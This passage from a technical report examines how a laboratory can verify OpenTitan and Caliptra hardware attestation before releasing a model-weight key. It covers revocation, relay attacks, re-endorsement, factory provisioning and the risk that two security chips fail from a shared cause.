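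Pigweed's profile includes a method that combines the two. The manufacturer keeps a hash of each chip's public key, and a certificate authority issues a certificate when anyone submits a key whose hash the manufacturer approves. The submitter doesn't need the private key, because the chip later proves that it has it. The manufacturer can withdraw a chip by no longer approving its key. But chips and verifiers may keep old certificates indefinitely, so the laboratory should request a new one for every release.

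### Revocation without expiry dates

An expiry date limits the damage from a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft. But Caliptra's IDevID and LDevID certificates, like OpenTitan's identity certificates, run until the year 9999. Pigweed's explanation for certificates that chips issue themselves is that a chip can't be expected to have a reliable clock when it issues them. Because these certificates won't expire while the server is in use, the laboratory has to check for revocation at every release throughout that time.

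CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors put the address of an Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service in each IDevID certificate. The service reports whether the authority has revoked a certificate. Vendors don't have to follow this recommendation, so the laboratory should find out before buying whether the vendor runs the service. Caliptra's firmware certificates take their dates from the signed firmware package. A vendor could use those dates to make old firmware unacceptable after, say, a year, but operators would then have to update in time.

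The laboratory should contact the status service over its own network connection. An attacker at the data center could save a favorable response, wait until the authority revokes the certificate, and then present the saved copy. If the laboratory accepts responses up to 24 hours old, a revoked chip can pass for up to a day. If the service doesn't answer, the laboratory should refuse to release the key, since otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by blocking the connection.

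A favorable response proves that the authority had not announced a revocation when it signed the response, so the laboratory relies on the authority to discover thefts and announce them promptly. If the operator's own authority has also endorsed the Owner Identity, that second certificate remains valid after the Silicon Creator revokes the first. OpenTitan expects the owner to keep a list that links the two identities, but the laboratory need not depend on that list if it checks both certificates.

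### When an update changes the Creator Identity

After some ROM_EXT updates, a genuine chip no longer matches its certificate. This depends on which value the ROM feeds into the derivation of the Creator Identity:

| Value | Effect of a ROM_EXT update |
|---|---|
| Hash of ROM_EXT | Every change to the code changes the identity |
| Binding value in ROM_EXT's manifest | The identity changes only if the Silicon Creator changes the value |
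| Hash of fuse settings | The identity stays the same |

Osorio's *Add ROM_EXT measurement to the keymgr* added a fuse option that selects the hash of ROM_EXT. A later OpenTitan test, *rom_e2e_keymgr_init_test.c*, checks for the hash of fuse settings if another fuse option is on, and for the manifest's value if it is off. OpenTitan's documentation for the first production release describes only the ROM_EXT hash and the manifest value, while its current documentation describes the fuse hash. Production chips probably use the fuse hash, because the published certificate format includes the fuse measurements, but Nuvoton would have to confirm this.

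A chip whose identity has changed still starts normally. According to a comment in OpenTitan's *dice_chain.c*, later attestation attempts "will fail in a detectable manner". The laboratory would see a valid Creator Identity certificate whose key doesn't match the signature on the next certificate. The same mismatch would appear if an attacker had attached a genuine chip's certificate to a false chain, so the laboratory can't assume that an update caused it.

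The chip then needs a new endorsement, but it has left the factory, where the authority could recognize it by a wafer secret. A registry makes it easier to replace the endorsement, which OpenTitan gives as a reason to use one. OpenTitan also acknowledges that, without a registry shared between organizations, a new owner has to trust the certificate that the current owner provides. The laboratory should reject the changed identity until the Silicon Creator confirms the new key, even if the operator vouches for it.

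### Where the reference values come from

The best reference value is a hash the laboratory calculated itself. If the developers publish the source and the build is reproducible (the same source always gives the same bytes), the laboratory can compile the firmware and hash the result. A match proves that the reported hash belongs to that source, but somebody still has to review the source to check that it is harmless. Under OpenTitan's specification, the ROM_EXT hash also covers the manifest, so the laboratory needs the exact manifest settings of the release.

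A vendor can instead publish a signed list of approved hashes. A match proves that the vendor approves of the firmware, but secure boot already proves almost the same thing if the same people sign the list and the firmware. The list is still useful because the vendor can remove a vulnerable version from it while chips continue to accept that version.

For closed firmware with no signed list, the laboratory must rely on the vendor's claims. It could record the hashes from a server it trusts and require other servers to match. That would reveal a server that differs, but not a backdoor they all share. The laboratory must also rely on the vendor for the fuse hashes, unless the vendor publishes the settings that were hashed.

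The laboratory should approve exact hashes instead of accepting any firmware above a minimum version. OpenTitan's *dice tcb.rs* lists version and security-version fields alongside the hashes in the certificate extension, but the signer chooses those numbers, so a malicious image can have a high one.

A chip can have the same code hashes as a production chip without being in a production state. According to OpenTitan, a chip in DEV accepts ROM_EXT images signed with production keys and can open debugging once ROM_EXT passes control to the owner's software. The debug flag in the Creator Identity certificate shows whether the chip is in a production state, as long as the laboratory trusts the authority that signed the certificate. If the certificate contains a numerical mode instead, the laboratory should accept only 1, which means normal operation. Rejecting only the debug value would let through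 a chip that hadn't been fully configured.

### Tying the answer to the connection

An attacker's computer could receive the challenge, forward it to a genuine server elsewhere and return that server's answer. Every check so far would succeed, and the laboratory would send the key to the attacker. To prevent this relay attack, the approved software on the server creates a key pair for the connection and includes the public key in what the chip signs:

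```
answer = Sign( attestation key, H( challenge | connection public key ) )
```

The laboratory encrypts the key to the weights with the connection public key from the answer. An attacker who relays the answer can't decrypt the key to the weights without the matching private key. If the attacker substitutes a different public key, signature verification fails.

This works only if the approved software creates the key pair itself and never asks the chip to sign a public key supplied by someone else, which the laboratory can check when it reviews the source. If so, the check proves that the recipient is the software that requested the signature. It doesn't prove where the server is, and measuring the response time won't help much. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the chip's response time varies by one millisecond, the laboratory can't distinguish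 the expected server from one 100 kilometers away. If location matters, the laboratory needs a record of which building each chip was installed in.

| Failure | What the attacker does | What the laboratory sees |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sends a saved answer | The signature covers an old challenge |
| Relay | Forwards the challenge to a genuine server | The connection key in the answer is not the attacker's |
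| Moved chip | Puts a genuine Earl Grey chip on another board | Perhaps only an unexplained outage, or new identities from the other components |
| Development chip | Uses an endorsed chip with debug access | The debug flag in the Creator Identity certificate |
| Stale revocation data | Blocks the status service or supplies an old response | No response, or one with an old date |
| Copied attestation key | Answers from another computer | Perhaps answers from two places at the same time |

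### What the main processor is running

A root of trust can work correctly and still mislead the laboratory about the server's firmware. Earl Grey's certificates cover only the chip's own software, so the owner's software has to measure the main processor's firmware, typically by reading it from a flash memory chip over SPI, a simple serial connection. An attacker with access to the motherboard can put a small device called an interposer on that connection to supply approved firmware to Earl Grey and different firmware to the processor. Earl Grey then accurately reports the firmware it read, which isn't the firmware the processor runs.

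Moving the chip to another board has a similar effect. The attacker can give the chip the expected firmware image while a different processor runs other code. That processor can then send the chip a connection key of the attacker's choice to sign. Unless the chip can identify its original processor, it can't distinguish this request from a legitimate one, and the protection against relay fails.

An attacker can't move a Caliptra block without moving the whole accelerator, but in passive mode Caliptra still depends on the accelerator's code for accurate measurements. Caliptra's ROM can store only eight measurements before its firmware starts. If the host chip sends more, CHIPS Alliance requires it to disable attestation until the next cold start, because the record would be incomplete.

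Startup measurements for the processor and accelerator don't cover the management controller, which, according to Richardson, usually has complete access to the main processor's memory, input and output hardware, and disk. Malicious firmware on the controller might be able to read the key to the weights after the laboratory has released it, so the controller needs its own report and reference values.

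If the server's processor supports AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX, the laboratory should also require a report from the processor. The processor measures the virtual machine that will receive the key and signs a report, which can include the connection public key if the virtual machine requests it. This removes most of the weakness that an interposer or a moved Earl Grey chip would exploit, because the signature comes from the processor that runs the software. The laboratory must then repeat the same seven steps with AMD's or Intel's root key, and use Earl Grey's report as additional evidence about the motherboard's firmware.

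## Taking over parts of the chain from the manufacturer

The laboratory starts each of these checks from a manufacturer's root key. If the manufacturer has endorsed a false key, every later step can succeed and the weights will still go to an attacker. A buyer who wants to rely less on the manufacturer can take over some of its work.

| Involvement | What it requires | Known cost | Whom the buyer no longer has to trust |
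|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the chip as shipped | The manufacturer's root key and revocation checks | Price of the product | Nobody drops out |
| Endorse its key again on receipt | A certificate authority, a registry and staff to admit each chip | No published figure | The manufacturer's endorser, for anything that happens after receipt |
| Run provisioning at the test house | An HSM on the factory floor, signed software and the manufacturer's consent | No published figure | The manufacturer's endorser |
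| Commission a chip | A design team, licenses for closed circuits, a foundry and a test house | No published total; boards for trying out the design cost $5,000 and $10,000 | The chip vendor, but not the foundry, mask maker, test house or suppliers of closed circuits |

If the laboratory rents its server, the operator will normally take ownership of the Earl Grey chip, but the laboratory may still be able to endorse a key in the accelerator.

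### Endorsing an OpenTitan chip again

OpenTitan's Owner Personalization gives the Owner Identity key a certificate from the Silicon Owner's own authority. The factory can do this, but OpenTitan encourages owners to plan for doing it after delivery, so that they can make full use of ownership transfer. The steps are:

1. The owner copies the chips' identifiers and Creator Identity certificates into its own registry.
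2. It takes ownership of the chip and loads its own software.
3. The host, which is the computer around the chip, reads the chip's certificates. The chain still ends at the Silicon Creator's authority.
4. The chip creates a temporary key pair. It uses its Owner Identity key to sign the temporary public key and any details needed for the new certificate.
5. The owner's provisioning service checks this signature against the chain and looks up the chip in the registry. It then signs a new Owner Identity certificate with the owner's intermediate key, and encrypts any further secrets for the temporary key.
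6. The host passes the certificate and secrets to the chip, which stores them.
7. The host reads the certificates again and checks that the chain now ends at the owner's authority.

The published steps don't include a random number from the provisioning service. The owner should add one so that nobody can replay an old message in step 4.

Once the owner has set up its own certificate chain, someone who steals the Silicon Creator's endorsement key can't pass off a laptop as one of the owner's chips, provided the owner's verifiers accept only the new chain. But the owner has to keep issuing certificates, because under OpenTitan's attestation specification the Owner Identity changes with every ownership transfer and whenever the owner changes a binding value in BL0.

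A laboratory that rents the server should ask for both the manufacturer's and the operator's certificate chains. If it checks only the operator's certificate, it merely replaces trust in the manufacturer with trust in the operator.

### The Open Compute Project's procedure

The Open Compute Project has a draft specification for device identity provisioning, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. One aim is to make it easier for an operator to check devices from many vendors, by using a single root key for all of them. The specification also allows several authorities to endorse keys in the same device, including a tenant who rents it, so the laboratory could issue its own certificate for an accelerator it doesn't own.

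CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* applies the specification to Caliptra. SPDM is a standard protocol that components in a server use to exchange certificates and measurements. The device keeps its certificates in numbered slots. By default, slot 0 holds the vendor's certificate and is read-only, slot 2 is for the owner and slot 3 for the tenant. An owner would proceed as follows:

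1. Check a report from the device using the vendor's certificate in slot 0.
2. Ask which key pairs the device has.
3. Ask which slot belongs to whom.
4. Send a random number and ask for a certificate request for one of the keys. Caliptra's firmware returns the request and the random number in a signed envelope. The owner checks the envelope and issues a certificate.
5. Install the certificate in slot 2.
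6. Read it back to confirm that the device stored it.
7. Use the new slot for later attestations.

The envelope is needed because an ordinary request is signed only by the key it concerns, so a laptop could produce one too. Caliptra signs the envelope with its AliasRT key, which the vendor's certificate chain already covers. Malicious firmware could put a laptop's public key in the envelope, so the owner also needs to check the firmware measurements in step 1.

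The owner or tenant can endorse the LDevID, AliasFMC or AliasRT key. An LDevID certificate remains usable after firmware updates. If the laboratory endorses AliasFMC instead, any change to the first-stage firmware gives the device a different AliasFMC key, and the laboratory's certificate no longer matches. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation and warns that the certificate works again if the device runs the old firmware again. If that firmware has a security flaw, the laboratory must revoke the certificate, which the specification leaves to other systems.

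Installing a certificate requires authorization, because otherwise an attacker could fill the slots with false certificates or wear out the flash by rewriting them. In CHIPS Alliance's design, the vendor, owner and tenant each have their own credential. Chips that haven't reached the production state also accept a publicly known test credential, which is another reason to check the life-cycle state first.

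The Open Compute Project's text still has "TODO" where it should explain how to discover a device's keys, how to install certificates and how the procedure works with confidential computing. The laboratory should therefore ask whether its accelerator supports the procedure.

### Why the first acceptance still depends on the manufacturer

The owner must have reason to believe a chip is genuine before endorsing it. Both procedures rely on the manufacturer's certificate for this. The Open Compute Project calls this trust "point-in-time" because it ends once the owner has issued its own certificate.

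Suppose the laboratory endorses a server's key in March, and a thief steals the vendor's endorsement key in June. The laboratory can keep using that server, but it needs other evidence before accepting a new one. If the thief had stolen the vendor's key in February and used it to pass off a laptop as the server in March, the laboratory would have endorsed the laptop. Revoking the vendor's certificate wouldn't revoke the laboratory's certificate, so the laboratory has to record which vendor certificate it relied on for each certificate it issues.

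Physical custody offers some evidence, independent of the manufacturer, that a key belongs to a real accelerator. An operator that receives 1,000 accelerators could connect each one to an isolated test bench, read its key and endorse only those 1,000 keys. An attacker could not get a laptop's key endorsed just by giving it a false vendor certificate, and would also have to slip a fake accelerator into the shipment. But the operator relies on the carriers and its own receiving staff, and it can't tell on the bench whether a chip contains a hardware Trojan.

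The operator also can't tell from custody alone whether somebody at the factory copied a chip's secrets. To protect against this, the operator can add new secrets on the bench and endorse a key that depends on them. Caliptra's field entropy serves this purpose. OpenTitan's owner secret should work similarly, because ROM_EXT replaces it with a new random value during ownership transfer. However, if the chip's noise source is predictable, an attacker may be able to calculate the new value too.

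A laboratory that endorses a rented accelerator over the network doesn't have physical custody of it. Unless the laboratory sends someone to inspect the machine, it relies entirely on the vendor's certificate when it first accepts the accelerator.

### Running provisioning at the test house

A large buyer could instead ask to issue the first certificate itself, as Caliptra's provisioning guidance allows when the vendor and owner are the same company. For an OpenTitan chip, the buyer would need its own provisioning appliance at the packaging company, the cloud services that support it, and a signed personalization program. OpenTitan has a tool to create and manage the factory keys in an HSM, but describes it as a work in progress.

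Google took a careful approach to this with its older Titan chips. According to Google Cloud, the chips get their identities in a locked room at the packaging company, with a camera in each corner and nobody inside. A machine feeds in the chips. Each chip generates its own secret and sends out its public key in a signed record. Another Titan chip, called a Scribe, also signs the record, which then goes into Google's registry.

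The Scribe holds its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so anyone who removes a Scribe from the room loses the key. The Scribe has to fetch an encrypted copy of the key from Google each time it starts. Google registers each Scribe's key at an in-person ceremony that requires a set number of authorized people.

The room is an important part of the protection. The new chip authenticates its record with a key embedded in the RTL, and an attacker might extract that key by taking apart another chip of the same design. To use the key for a false identity, the attacker would still have to get a fake device in front of a Scribe.

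Google hasn't said whether Earl Grey chips go through a room like this. Even if they do, the foundry could have altered the silicon earlier, and whoever signs ROM_EXT could still authorize malicious code. A buyer who runs provisioning controls the certificates but must still trust the foundry and the ROM_EXT signer.

### Buying the chip or manufacturing it

Google said in March 2026 that readers could buy OpenTitan from a commercial partner or manufacture it themselves. But lowRISC says the current chips, from Nuvoton and Rivos, are "not open-market parts".

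In its 2024 press release, reproduced by Design & Reuse, Nuvoton promised a chip for "Google products and the open market". In February 2025, CNX Software reported that the production chip would soon be available on Voyager 1, a demonstration board from lowRISC. A researcher could examine the chip on such a board, but an operator couldn't equip servers that way. A large customer might be able to negotiate a supply contract with Nuvoton, though a small laboratory probably can't.

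The license allows anyone to manufacture OpenTitan, but the published files aren't enough. lowRISC says that, besides the closed circuits, a manufacturer needs vendor-specific software and considerable security expertise, and that certification takes specialized laboratories and a lot of work. lowRISC "strongly" recommends joining the project, partly because members get advice from companies that have already taken the design to production. lowRISC also sells engineering help, including adapting the design to another foundry.

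None of these organizations has published the total cost. The only public prices are for hardware to run the design on an FPGA. lowRISC announced the Bergen Board at $5,000 and the Luna Board at $10,000. A real chip also needs masks, licenses, testing and years of engineers' time, so the total is almost certainly in the millions of dollars. Earl Grey took nearly three years to reach customers, even with an experienced team and a finished digital design.

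Google's statement therefore describes the license accurately, but not what most buyers could do in 2026. Rivos manufactured an OpenTitan design, but it already needed a design team and a foundry for the server chip it was developing.

A company that commissions its own chip becomes the Silicon Creator. It chooses the private netlist constants, controls the endorsement key and signs ROM_EXT. It still has to trust the foundry and the other suppliers, and it takes on the risk of its own mistakes. A laboratory with its own Earl Grey chip would also have to persuade the data center to install it, and the chip wouldn't attest to what the accelerator is running. To control the accelerator's built-in root of trust, the laboratory would have to commission the accelerator itself.

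### Limiting what the remaining authorities can do

Most buyers will leave the endorsement and signing keys with a manufacturer. Several measures can make those keys harder to misuse, but few are confirmed for the chips in use.

| Measure | Confirmed for these chips | Proposed, planned or used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve a signature | Not confirmed for Earl Grey or for any Caliptra vendor | Google does this for Titan; OpenTitan recommends it for owner keys |
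| Two companies must sign firmware | Caliptra requires it once an owner has installed a key | OpenTitan deliberately moved away from it |
| Public log of firmware or certificates | None seems to exist | OpenTitan describes a registry with controlled access |
| Outside audit of the design | Yes, for both projects | CHIPS Alliance plans further reviews |
| Published audit of the factory's keys | None seems to exist | Certification schemes can cover production sites |
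| Second manufacturer | None for Earl Grey | Winbond and zeroRISC announced an integrated OpenTitan part in 2024 |

If a signature requires approval from any three of five people, one dishonest employee can't misuse the key, and the authority can still sign when two people are unavailable. Google keeps the key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline HSM with this kind of control. Google Cloud also describes an offline authority for Titan's identity certificates, in which a group of administrators checks requests against the manufacturing registry. But people can't examine each of 100,000 chips, so they could still miss a false entry in the registry.

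*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, an HSM built from 120 security chips. Each chip in a group generates its own share of a private key, and the chips sign together without assembling the whole key. As long as one chip in the group is uncompromised, the others can't reconstruct the key. An endorser could use this design to avoid relying on a single maker of HSMs, although neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra seems to have adopted it.

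A public log would make misuse easier to detect. The authority would add every certificate and firmware hash to a list that anyone can copy, and would publish summaries of the list, each including a hash of all earlier entries. If someone deleted an entry, the hashes would no longer match. The laboratory would reject any certificate or firmware that wasn't in the log.

A log would probably work better for firmware than for certificates. If the Silicon Creator signed a special ROM_EXT for one customer's server, reviewers would see an entry that matched no announced release. A false chip certificate would look like any other entry. To detect it, somebody would have to compare the number of certificates in the log with the number of chips the factory had delivered. Vendors may not want to reveal how many chips they sell, though an auditor could compare the numbers confidentially.

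Audits depend on what the vendor chooses to have examined. NCC Group explains that every S.A.F.E. review starts from a threat model. According to a guide from the security company Fox-IT, reviewers publish nothing unless the vendor asks them to, but a vendor must publish the short report to claim the program's endorsement. A missing report could therefore mean that no review took place or that the vendor kept it private. CHIPS Alliance also plans to support FIPS 140-3 for the development kit of Caliptra's MCU, according to its 2025 slides.

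A second manufacturer would protect buyers from shortages, and Google mentions several reliable suppliers as an advantage of an open design. A second manufacturer makes attestation safer only if the laboratory requires evidence from both. If the laboratory accepts a chip from either manufacturer, a failure at either one could admit an impostor. The announced second supplier also isn't fully separate from the first, since zeroRISC (2024) describes Nuvoton as an affiliate of Winbond.

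### Requiring two chips from different chains

Suppose the laboratory releases its key only if two chips from different supply chains both approve the server. Mavroudis and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a group of *k* chips is secure, assuming that the chips fail independently:

```
P(secure) = 1 - P(error)^k
```

If each chip has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.01%. These percentages are hypothetical, because nobody knows the real ones. Now add a 0.2% chance of some shared cause that compromises both chips at once:

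```
independent failures:    0.01 x 0.01              = 0.0001      (0.01%)
with a shared cause:     0.002 + 0.998 x 0.0001   = 0.0020998   (about 0.21%)
```

The second chip still helps, because a single chip exposed to the same shared cause would have a risk of about 1.2%. But the shared cause accounts for about 95% of the remaining risk. A third chip with the same weakness would lower the total risk only to about 0.20%, so the laboratory would gain more by looking for shared causes than by adding chips.

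This calculation assumes that an attacker must defeat both chips. In the laboratory's server, the Earl Grey chip reports on the motherboard and the Caliptra block on the accelerator. If approved software on the main processor sends the weights to any accelerator with a valid certificate, an attacker with a false accelerator identity doesn't need to compromise Earl Grey. A failure of either chip could then expose the weights, so if each has an independent 1% risk of failure, the total risk is about 2%. To get the benefit of two chips, the laboratory needs both to check the same thing, such as the main processor's firmware.

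The two projects also share hardware designs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* states that Caliptra's random number generator and AES encryption block reuse existing code. They have the same names and functions as blocks in OpenTitan's production release. Trippel and colleagues say that Caliptra's life-cycle controller is based on OpenTitan's, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) refers to OpenTitan for details of the fuse controller.

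| Shared design | Where Caliptra uses it | What a common flaw might do |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy source and random number generator | Core, if the vendor selects the internal generator | Make secret keys predictable |
| AES block | Core, version 2 | Expose encrypted data, though it probably wouldn't falsify a report |
| Life-cycle controller | Subsystem | Open debug access on a finished chip |
| Fuse controller | Subsystem | Expose or alter secrets and settings |

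A chip that uses Caliptra in passive mode may share few of these blocks. Caliptra's main processor is also a VeeR EL2, while Earl Grey's is an Ibex. Where the projects do share blocks, tests and fixes from one can help the other. But a vendor can't fix the RTL of chips already in servers, so a flaw found late in a shared block could affect chips from both projects.

Some organizations are involved in both chains. Google Cloud lists OpenTitan and Caliptra among the projects that Google contributes to and uses in its hardware or software. Nuvoton makes Earl Grey and belongs to Caliptra's community. It also said in 2024 that it had supplied management controllers for Google's servers for a decade, so one company might make both the security chip and the controller on a motherboard. The foundry and test companies for Earl Grey aren't public, so the laboratory can't rule out that the accelerator's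 vendor uses the same ones. The laboratory should ask both vendors which companies they use.

Elliptic-curve signatures are another possible shared cause of failure, because a large enough quantum computer could forge them for both chips. Requiring Caliptra's ML-DSA chain would prevent this only for Caliptra.

The laboratory's key server could also cause a joint failure. If one program checks both reports, a single mistake in it might let two false reports through. The laboratory could run two separately written verifiers on different machines and release the key only when both accept the reports.
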